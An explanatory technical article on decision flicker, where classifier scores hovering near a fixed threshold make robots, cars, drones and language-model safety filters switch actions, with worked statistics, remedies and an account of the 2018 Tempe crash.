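# Decision flicker when a classifier's score drives discrete rules

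## What decision flicker is

Decision flicker is the repeated switching of an automated system between two actions without any lasting change in its surroundings. It occurs in systems that apply fixed rules to the output of a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to label pictures, sounds or text. The classifier gives each label a score, and the rules pick an action by comparing that score with a cut-off. When the score stays close to the cut-off, small changes move it from one side to the other, and the action switches each time. Such systems include cars that brake based on camera images, drones that pick their own landing sites, and software agents that can act only when a rule allows it.

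Take a delivery robot on a pavement. Its camera takes ten frames a second, and for every frame a classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the label "pedestrian ahead". One rule governs the wheels: stop if the number is at least 0.5, otherwise go. Suppose somebody is standing still, half hidden behind a parked van. Over one second the classifier might output this:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
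|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Command | go | stop | stop | go | go | stop | stop | go | stop | go |

The person has not moved, and every score is within 0.04 of the cut-off, yet the command changes six times. Whether a change in the score crosses the cut-off matters more than its size. The score rises by 0.03 from frame 1 to frame 2 and again from frame 6 to frame 7, but only the first rise makes the robot brake. The second leaves the command unchanged, as would a jump from 0.53 to 0.99.

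### From the camera to the wheels

The camera's sensor turns light into pixel values, and the classifier turns those values into a score, the number it outputs for a label. A rule compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the permitted action changes. The result sets the robot's mode, which is the action the rules currently allow, here "stop" or "go". The motors carry out that action, and whether the robot moves or stops affects what the camera captures in the next frame.

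A classifier's score estimates how likely something is, and the threshold determines what to do about it. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares this to estimating the chance of rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. Training produces the score, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and 0.5 has no special status. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) built a system for a robot arm that stacks blocks, and settled on a threshold of 0.5 for "this block is on that one" and 0.3 for relations such as "left of" and "close to". Using separate thresholds raised the system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.28 to 0.68.

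Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the same chain for cars and drones and warn that information about uncertainty can disappear at every boundary along it. In the delivery robot, the threshold removes this information completely, since 0.51 and 0.99 both reach the wheels as "stop". This is also why the usual accuracy figures for a camera system are a poor guide to how the machine behaves. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, point out that when a robot works near people, an error in locating a person affects the robot only if it changes the stop-or-proceed decision.

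The score also does not measure danger. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a robot's detector had an average confidence of 0.870 for people and 0.613 for cabinets at a similar distance. Detection confidence explained 9.1% of the variation in risk from one control cycle to the next, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%.

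Flip rate and detection delay measure how well the chain behaves over time. The flip rate is the number of mode changes per frame or per second. The robot made six mode changes over nine frame-to-frame steps, so its flip rate was 0.67 per frame, or 6.7 per second. The detection delay is the time between a real change in the world and the mode change that should follow it. If a pedestrian steps into the robot's path at frame 3 and the command turns to "stop" at frame 6, the delay is 0.3 seconds.

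Neither number means much alone. For example, a robot that never stops for anyone has a flip rate of zero. *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar case in a test called Threshold Hover, in which a signal wobbles around a decision boundary for a long time before crossing it for good. An agent trained with REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method, scored zero for oscillation, the best possible score, because it never committed to a decision.

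### Real changes, flicker and self-made oscillation

The robot's log shows that "go" became "stop" but not why, and the right response depends on the reason.

A decision may change because the world has changed. For example, a child runs out in front of a robot, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.9, and the robot brakes. This change needs no remedy, and anything that slows the response does harm.

A decision can also change when the scene has stayed the same and only the score has moved, which is flicker proper. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "detector flicker" for a similar fault in video software, where an object in plain view drops below the confidence threshold for a frame or so. The system fills these gaps by continuing to report any object it recently detected with high confidence, for a few frames, at the position predicted from its motion. On dashcam video,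 this raised average precision, a standard accuracy measure, from about 0.575 to 0.617, which suggests that many of the gaps were flicker and few were real disappearances. The remedies for flicker all discount brief changes, for instance by averaging scores over several frames (smoothing) or by setting a higher threshold for entering a mode than for leaving it (hysteresis).

Decision flicker can affect physical systems. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated cars whose rule-based brakes relied on a learned detector. The brakes never oscillated in 720 runs with normal perception, but they oscillated in 52.4% of runs when the researchers made detections alternate from one frame to the next, even where each single error was small. Outside simulation, the best-known case of an unstable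 label is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car's software relabelled a pedestrian several times before the car hit her.

Telling flicker from real change is harder than the robot example suggests, because a moving camera also changes the picture. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured the share of pixels in drone video that changed label between one sampled frame and the next, and found 15.7% to 29.5% across three labelling systems. For one system, the researchers then corrected for the drone's motion by using depth measurements to match the same physical points in both frames. This lowered the scene-averaged figure from 30.25% to 26.24%. Most of the label changes therefore remained after the correction, though alignment errors could account for some of them.

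Sometimes a score even moves in the wrong direction. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a rainy night scene in which detection confidence rose to about 0.68 when the object was 16.55 metres away, then dropped as the distance shrank.

The system's own action can also move the score and cause flicker without any noise. Suppose the delivery robot's nose dips when it brakes, so the camera loses the pedestrian's head and shoulders and the score falls to 0.4. The rule now permits "go". As the robot rolls off, it levels out, the whole person comes back into view, the score rises to 0.6, and the robot brakes again. Averaging the scores cannot end this loop, because the average falls towards 0.4 while the robot stands and rises towards 0.6 while it rolls, so each mode still leads to the other.

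*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) gives an even simpler example. An agent on a grid always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" value. Cell A has the value 0.1, and its lowest neighbour is B, at 0.3. B's other neighbours are at 0.4, so the agent moves back and forth between A and B forever. Howard lists this separately from "action flip-flop", where a planner has two equally good routes and something as small as a rounding error can change its choice each time it replans. A small penalty for undoing the last move stops this back-and-forth. For the robot, one could mount the camera so that braking no longer tilts it. Both fixes change the loop between action and input, which cleaning up the score would leave in place.

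### Why learned perception meets fixed rules

A single network could instead map pixels straight to wheel commands, with no explicit threshold. Engineers keep the rules because they can read them, audit them and prove things about them.

Zheng and colleagues argue that safety requirements are about objects, distances and the order of events, and that pixels contain none of these until something has labelled them. They also argue that formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification) scales badly to large networks but works much better on a short list of rules.

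*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the practical benefits of this approach in a drone that looks for a place to land. A small network divides the camera image into regions such as grass, water or person, and fixed logical rules then determine which regions are safe. A language model helped draft the rules, but experts checked them before any flight, and no neural network runs in the rule stage. Engineers can trace every verdict to the facts and rules that produced it, and they can change a rule without retraining. The system chose a safe spot in 61 of 72 simulated landing scenarios, compared with 37 to 57 for four competing methods.

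Qian and colleagues' rules work with probabilities instead of forcing every fact to be true or false at the start. This postpones the threshold, but the gain looks modest, since a version with plain true-or-false logic chose safely in 58 scenarios. Because a drone must either land or not, the rules still need a threshold at the end, where a region counts as safe only if its safety score exceeds a set value.

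In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) explained why this problem is so hard to eliminate. He argued that no physical mechanism can make a discrete decision about a continuously varying input within a guaranteed time. For any time limit, there is some starting point close enough to the boundary that the mechanism is still undecided when time runs out. A driver at a railway crossing, for example, may start, hesitate, and switch between brake and accelerator. The robot's computer always gets an answer on time because it compares two stored numbers on a fixed clock, but near the boundary its answers alternate.

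Adding a third mode, such as "creep forward" for scores near 0.5, has the benefit of smaller steps between modes, but it doesn't eliminate flicker. Lamport points out that a driver who plans to stop whenever he cannot decide must still decide whether he can decide. Similarly, a robot that creeps at scores between 0.4 and 0.6 has two thresholds instead of one, and a score hovering around 0.6 causes flicker just as one hovering around 0.5 did before.

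Another option is to replace the discrete rules with a speed that varies smoothly with the score. Lamport acknowledges that this sometimes works. It suits a robot approaching a crowd better than one halfway across a road. It also treats the score as a measure of danger, which is unwise given the figures for people and cabinets.

So the threshold stays, but the proofs do not cover the classifier's decision there. A proof can establish that the robot halts within half a metre whenever the mode is "stop", but it does not cover the frame in which the person scored 0.49, just under the threshold. Verification methods that account for perception error have a different difficulty. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that uncertainty about what the system perceives can leave it possibly in "cruise control"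 and possibly in "avoid obstacle" at once, and the analysis then has to follow both. Engineers usually set the threshold by testing, and Zheng and colleagues say bluntly that tuning a number on test data does not give a formal guarantee.

### Fewer false changes, later true ones

Every remedy that suppresses false changes delays some true ones. If the robot may stop only after three consecutive frames at or above 0.5, the command in the table is always "go", because the score never stays that high for more than two frames. This removes the flicker, but the robot no longer reacts to the person behind the van. Even when someone walks into plain view and scores 0.9 in every frame, the rule delays the stop by two frames, during which the robot travels 30 centimetres at 1.5 metres a second.

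In Ganiuly and colleagues' car simulations, requiring an obstacle to persist for three frames before emergency braking cut false emergency stops by 63.7%. But braking late can be dangerous. In other runs, where the perception system lost the car in front for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of those runs ended in a collision. Waiting is less of a problem for Qian and colleagues' drone, which accepts a landing site only if no frame in a short window shows a hazard there, because a hovering drone can usually spare the time.

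This trade-off between errors and time adds to an older one between two kinds of error. Taiwo and Ekechi placed simulated stationary robots in real video of pedestrians. In one street scene, a rule that stopped the robot when a person came within half a metre stopped it needlessly 1.1% of the time and missed 40.6% of the dangerous moments. Adding a safety margin for uncertainty about the person's position reduced the misses to 15.1% but raised the needless stopping to 11.7% of the time.

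Statisticians have studied the trade-off between false alarms and delay for decades as "quickest change detection", which means detecting a change in noisy data that arrive one at a time. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that with no limit on false alarms, the best policy would be to announce an object in the first frame. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal shifts slightly at sample 500. With the alarm level at 2, a standard method detects the shift 60 samples later. Lowering the level to 1 would detect it sooner, but would also raise a false alarm at sample 112.

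No cleverness gets around this entirely. Xie and colleagues set out a lower bound on the average delay, measured for the least convenient moment of change. When false alarms are rare, the bound is approximately

delay ≥ |log α| / D

where α is the permitted rate of false alarms per sample and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the data look before and after the change. For the robot, suppose that the scores scatter in a bell curve and that a pedestrian's arrival raises their average by one standard deviation. D is then 0.5. If the operator tolerates one false stop an hour, or one in 36,000 frames, the bound comes to about 21 frames, which is two seconds. Tolerating one a minute brings it down to about 13 frames. These figures are rough, and probably flattering, because the formula assumes that each frame is independent of the last, while neighbouring video frames resemble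 each other and so add less information.

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, proved a similar limit for a system that must run for a whole working period with little chance of any false alarm. The minimum delay for any detector grows with the logarithm of the period's length, so a longer period adds only a little delay.

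D has a much larger effect on the number of frames. If a pedestrian's arrival raised the average score by two standard deviations instead of one, D would be four times as large, and the 21 frames would shrink to about five. Raising D takes a classifier that separates the two situations better, or a better view of the person behind the van, because rules and filters placed after the score cannot change it for the better.

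## Why a score keeps crossing its threshold

The delivery robot's score varied between 0.46 and 0.54 even though the person behind the van stood still. In a camera system, most of this variation comes from changes in the image, which happen when the robot shakes and shifts the view by a fraction of a pixel, a cloud passes, or the video encoder discards different details from one frame to the next. A language model's score can vary even on identical text, because the model usually picks words partly at random and its arithmetic involves rounding.

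### Small changes in the picture

Image classifiers react to changes that people would hardly notice. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured how often a classifier kept its label after a random shift of the image. A standard vision transformer kept its label for 91.4% of images after whole-pixel shifts and 89.8% after shifts involving half pixels. A redesigned network kept its label for 99.4% of half-pixel shifts and was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate, so much of this instability seems to come from the network's design. These tests used ImageNet, which has a thousand possible labels, and a yes-or-no label would probably flip less often.

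Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild edits to photographs and counted the labels that changed. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed for three of the edits on three sets of photographs, averaged over four older image networks.

| Edit | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | STL-10 (96 × 96) | Intel Scene (150 × 150) |
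|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 2° | 9.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Brighten by 10% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Compress as JPEG, quality 75 | 21.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The objects stayed recognisable. A vision-language model judged 360 edited images and gave each one its original class. The size of an edit was a poor predictor of its effect. On CIFAR-10, compression moved the pixel values about half as far as brightening did, yet it changed nearly eight times as many labels. The tiny CIFAR-10 images can be relevant even to a robot with a modern camera, because a distant pedestrian may also cover only a few dozen pixels.

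Kalita and Singh also proved a condition that every flip must meet. A network first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes that an edit causes in all the logits. The label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ as a vector. For a rival label to overtake the winner, the winner's fall and the rival's rise must together make up at least γ, and two entries of a vector can never add up to more than √2 times its length.

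This gives a test that takes little work. An engineer measures the right-hand side on sample images, which need no labels, and sets a cut-off that few of them exceed. The engineer then treats a new image as safe from flips if its gap is above the cut-off. The chance that an image passes this test and flips anyway stayed below the chosen level in all 84 runs. The guarantee covers only the edits in the test and images similar to the sample, so it would not hold in fog or with a new camera.

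A classifier's score can change from frame to frame even when nothing in the scene moves. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) describes a test on motionless 3D models, using a flicker-free lamp and frames taken straight from the camera to avoid compression. These measures improved the results, but the number of detected objects still fluctuated. Noise in the camera's sensor is the most likely remaining cause. Taherin and colleagues attribute dropped detections outside the laboratory to partial occlusion, changing light, motion blur and changes in an object's apparent size. Detections from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also jitter.

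Researchers have measured this instability since at least 2019. An early benchmark, ImageNet-P, recorded how often a label flipped along a sequence of slightly altered images. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) used real video instead of artificial edits, taking the five frames before and after each of 56,209 chosen frames, at 15 frames a second. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), people checked by hand that neighbouring frames looked alike and showed the same object, because an object can leave the picture within a few frames.

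### When the input is identical

A rule can also take its label from a language model, for instance by blocking a request that the model labels harmful. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token.

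Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. The verdict varied across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. With the temperature fixed at 1, it varied for about 13% to 24%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that, in every configuration, models sometimes failed on fixed prompts, and that they failed more often at higher temperatures.

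Larsen's percentages count requests whose verdict ever changed, so they grow with the number of runs and don't show how often the verdict on a given request changes. In one example, a request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers. If the model answered independently each time with those frequencies, two successive verdicts would differ roughly 60% of the time. Copyright was by far the least stable topic, with 89% of requests getting fewer than 16 matching verdicts out of 20, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. Verdicts seem to vary most on topics where the models' training sets no clear boundary.

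Larsen's models also gave varying verdicts for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, where sampling plays no part. The judge caused some of this variation, including at least 9 of one model's 81 cases, and rounding probably caused much of the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. One person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

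The company asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, in a speed test on a smaller model, the best repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change the output. It found the effect strongest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

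Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over 50 runs of each setting on four models and four kinds of chip. Larger batches caused larger variations. The logits varied by about the same amount whatever the probability, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9. The conversion from logits to probabilities explains this. With two options, a small change δ in the logit z changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and only 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

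Moving the threshold to 0.99, where scores hardly move, would not help an input whose score hovers at 0.99, because a much smaller move is enough to cross there. The conversion from logits to scores preserves their order, so the score crosses its threshold exactly when the logit crosses the matching value. A decision's stability therefore depends on its distance from the threshold in logits, relative to the size of the noise.

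### How often the score crosses

Let p be the probability that the score is at or above the threshold in any one frame, and suppose for now that each frame's noise is independent of the last. The mode changes if one frame is above and the next below, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The flip rate per frame is therefore

2p(1 − p)

The chance of a flip from one frame to the next is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. At the robot's ten frames a second, that is five flips a second. The robot's score was at or above 0.5 in five of the ten frames, so the formula predicts 4.5 changes over nine steps, and the six in the log are well within chance variation. The rate falls slowly as p moves away from 0.5. A score that is above the threshold 90% of the time still causes 1.8 flips a second, and one that is above it 99% of the time causes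 about one every five seconds.

Neighbouring video frames are alike, however, and so is their noise. Suppose the score follows a bell curve centred on the threshold. Let X and Y be its distances from the threshold in two successive frames, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is new noise, independent of X. Now plot X and Z as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. Because they are independent and follow the same bell curve, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X is positive in the right half of the plane. Y is positive in another half-plane, which is the first one turned by the angle whose cosine is r. X and Y have opposite signs only in the two wedges where the half-planes disagree, and each wedge is as wide as that angle. Together they take up 2 arccos(r) out of a full turn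 of 2π, so the flip rate per frame is

arccos(r) / π

At ten frames a second, the formula gives 5 flips a second for r = 0, about 1.4 for r = 0.9 and 0.45 for r = 0.99. So even a score that barely changes between frames can reverse the robot's command about every two seconds. A real score cannot follow a bell curve exactly because it must stay between 0 and 1, but one can apply the formula to its logit, which crosses the corresponding threshold in the same frames.

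The formulas also apply when the score's average is above or below the threshold. The table gives flips per second at ten frames per second.

| Distance of the average from the threshold | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The average score's distance from the threshold affects the crossing rate more than correlation does. Moving the average from the threshold to three standard deviations away cuts the rate about a hundredfold or more in every column. Reducing noise also lowers the rate, because the same distance then spans more standard deviations.

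A higher frame rate can make a score cross its threshold more often. Suppose the correlation between frames decays exponentially with time, so that it is 0.9 for frames 0.1 seconds apart and 0.974 for frames 0.025 seconds apart. Going from 10 to 40 frames a second then roughly doubles the flips, from 1.4 to 2.9 a second. If the noise varies smoothly at that time scale, the number of flips a second levels off instead. The extra frames do not reduce the noise itself. In a test described in *PaniCar* (2025), a phone filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof at 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames a second, and the range of the detector's confidence was the same at every frame rate.

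### What happens near the boundary

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *D²-Monitor*) measured crossings directly in diffusion language models, which write a whole passage at once and refine it over a series of steps. At each step, a simple classifier called a probe placed the model's internal state on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. The team recorded the margin, meaning the distance to that boundary, and checked whether the next step fell on the other side.

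In all four models, steps close to the boundary were much more likely to cross it next, and this likelihood dropped sharply with distance, to almost zero beyond a small margin. The bell-curve model predicts the same shape. With r = 0.9 and an average at the threshold, a score exactly on the threshold has a 50% chance of being on the other side in the next frame. The chance falls to 15% for a score half a standard deviation away and 2% for a score a full standard deviation away.

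A low-margin step also tended to be followed by several more, and the chance of still being near the boundary declined only gradually, so flicker should come in bursts.

Liu and colleagues used the number of low-margin steps as a warning sign. The probe's F1 score was about 90% on texts with no low-margin steps, but between 55% and 77% on texts with the most. Prompts that people wrote to fool safety filters made up 47% of the test set and 67% to 89% of the texts with the most low-margin steps. Their system sends texts with many such steps to a stronger probe, which improved accuracy with little extra computation. The steps are stages of writing with no fixed duration, so the measured curves don't show how many seconds a camera's score would stay near its threshold.

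### Why calibration does not cure flicker

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Of all the frames that score 0.7, for example, 70% should contain a pedestrian. Calibration concerns averages over many cases, so improving it does not necessarily reduce flicker in a single case over time. If half of all views like the one behind the van contain a person, the calibrated score for that view is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, noise of 0.01 in either direction still switches the robot between "stop" and "go".

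Temperature scaling, the usual way to repair calibration, divides every logit by the same positive constant. With two labels, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of zero, and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change a logit's sign. If the threshold is 0.5, every frame therefore stays on the same side of it, and the robot flips in the same frames as before. With any other threshold, scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold, so some scenes stop flickering and others start.

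Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, Kalita and Singh found no significant link between calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and their measure of stability, which combines changes of label with changes of confidence. One network had a calibration error of only 0.009 on CIFAR-10, yet mild edits changed 8.8% of its labels. On STL-10, the same type of network had a calibration error of 0.048, but the edits changed only 2.6% of its labels.

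Flicker depends on how many cases fall close to the threshold. If half of all frames on a street contain a pedestrian, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every frame is perfectly calibrated and its decision never flips, but the robot never moves.

### Finding flicker in a log

To study flicker, engineers need to log the time, raw score and mode of every frame. They can then easily count mode changes, but some of these will be correct responses to real events.

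The clearest test is a scene in which nothing moves, because every mode change there is false. Feeding the same recorded input through the system repeatedly narrows the cause further, because any changes between runs must come from the computation.

For moving scenes, someone has to label the real events. *STRIDE* (2026) presents a system that watches live video and chooses when to respond. The evaluation counts the system's on/off changes separately in the minute before each labelled event, during it and in the minute after. A baseline model switched much more often than *STRIDE* in all three periods. The same method works for the robot. The first change to "stop" after a pedestrian arrives is the response, and the time between the two is the detection delay. Any further changes before the pedestrian leaves are flicker.

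*Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) evaluates software that identifies the tissue layer in front of an instrument as a surgeon pushes it through the abdominal wall. Clinicians labelled only some of the frames. The evaluation counts how many times per minute the predicted label changes, and makes the same count for the clinicians' labels as a guide to how much real change to expect. It also reports the share of predicted changes that go back to a shallower layer, which are suspicious while the instrument is moving inwards. The clinicians' labels show only that the instrument reached the innermost layers sometime between the last shallower frame and the first deeper one, so a predicted arrival within that interval counts as having no error.

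Sparse labels can hide flicker, because two labelled frames can agree even if the label changed and changed back between them. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* maps a drone's labels onto fixed points on the ground and reports that the labels for each point agreed 95.7% on average. This figure is misleading because the average point had only about 1.5 observations, and a point with a single observation agrees with itself by definition. Sampling more frames revealed more disagreement. A log should therefore keep every frame that the rules acted on.

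When nobody has marked events, *PTC-IoU* (2026) offers a rough substitute. It matches boxes of the same class that overlap by at least half in neighbouring frames, and divides the confidence the two frames share by their total confidence, counting the shared part once. The result falls when a detection vanishes or its confidence drops, so it can reveal trouble before the mode changes. However, it also falls when an object really leaves the scene, just as it does when the detector misses an object that is still there.

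A flip rate averaged over hours can also make short bursts of flicker look harmless. A robot that meets one ambiguous pedestrian an hour and flickers five times a second for ten seconds averages one flip every 72 seconds. It is better to report the flip rate over the worst ten seconds as well. The length of gaps in detection also matters, since ten missed frames in a row are usually worse for a robot than ten single misses. *Following the Flow* (2026) therefore measures the average length of unbroken detection and the longest run of misses, each as a fraction of the time the object was present.

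Neither independent noise nor noise that is positively correlated between frames can keep the flip rate above 0.5 per frame. If the rate stays that high, something must be pushing each frame's score to the opposite side of the threshold from the last. One candidate is a feedback loop between the robot's braking and its camera.

*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) warns that anything that makes the output change less will raise its consistency scores, even if accuracy suffers. Kalita and Singh saw stable errors that no one had tried to produce. On retinal scans, their four older networks were right only 62% to 65% of the time but kept the same label through more than 91% of the edits.

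## How rules magnify a changing label

A score that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 has barely changed, so the harm depends on the rules that use the label. Rules can magnify the change by triggering a very different action, deleting what the system recorded under the old label, restarting a half-finished plan, or making one decision depend on several unstable labels.

### How a small change grows

If the delivery robot's speed fell steadily from 1.5 metres a second at a score of 0 to zero at a score of 1, a rise of 0.02 in the score would slow the robot by 3 centimetres a second. With a threshold at 0.5, the same rise can stop it, a change fifty times as large. A flip does more harm when the two actions differ more, so switching between "go" and "ease off" does less damage than switching between "go" and "emergency stop".

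Many systems also keep a track of each object, a record of its past positions, because a single position cannot show its speed or direction. If the rules tie the track to the label, a new label starts a new track, and the system treats a person halfway across the road as an object that has just appeared.

A long enough gap in detection has the same effect. In *ADPerf* (2025), a simulated car running the open-source driving software Autoware had to change lanes within 60 metres, and did so in 30 seconds. Adding four vehicles to the next lane slowed the detector, and the share of frames that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. The software dropped those frames. The tracker treated any object missing for more than a second as gone, so the object had no past positions when it was detected again. Its predicted path was then poor, new detections contradicted it, and the car replanned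 so often that it stopped permanently, although the lane change was safe. Slow computing caused these gaps, but detection scores that stayed below the threshold for more than a second would trigger the same rule. In a separate test with another path predictor, gaps of at most two frames did little harm, increasing the average error along the predicted paths by at most 0.24 metres.

Missing an object for even a few frames can lead to a collision if the planner replaces its plan at once. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path, then failed to detect them for a few frames and made a new plan that ignored the pedestrian. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could not avoid the collision.

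Restarting wastes time even when every plan is sound. Suppose a robot arm needs 20 frames to pick up a block and starts again whenever a label changes. If the label has a 10% chance of changing in each frame, independently of the others, the arm needs 72 frames on average. At 20%, it needs 429 frames, or about 43 seconds instead of the two seconds it would take without restarts. A language-model agent that rewrites its plan after every rejection can lose time similarly.

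Finally, a rule may combine several labels. Suppose the robot may cross a road only if five labels all allow it, and each label does so in 95% of frames, independently of the others. One such label flips at a rate of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 per frame. All five allow the crossing in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of frames, so the joint condition flips at a rate of

2 × 0.774 × 0.226 = 0.35 per frame

At ten frames a second, that is 3.5 flips a second instead of about one. Joining labels does not always add flicker. If each label allowed the crossing only half the time, a single label would flip 0.5 times per frame, but the joint condition would flip only 0.06 times per frame. All five labels would agree to allow the crossing in only one frame in 32, so the robot would hardly ever cross. Joining labels therefore adds flicker when each label is fairly reliable, which is when engineers are least likely to expect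 it.

The calculation overstates the problem if the labels share noise. If a camera shake changes all five labels in the same frames, the joint condition flips no more often than a single label. Wu and Yu point out that labels can also constrain each other, since a block with another block on top cannot have a clear top. Their system uses such constraints to adjust the scores before planning.

### The Tempe crash

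On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

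Uber's software labelled each object and used the label to predict what the object would do. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also used an object's past positions in its prediction, but stopped using them whenever the label changed.

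| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
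| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour for most of this time and slowed slightly only because it was due to turn right. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around the object, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

The woman was walking steadily across the road, and a few of her past positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. It also failed while the label was stable. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it kept the label "bicycle" and predicted that she would stay in the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while the label remained "pedestrian", and it never gave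 her that label.

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back its brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Action suppression thus had the same purpose as a confirmation timer, which makes a system wait until a new label has lasted for a while.

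After the second had passed, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely. It was too late to prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 39 miles an hour.

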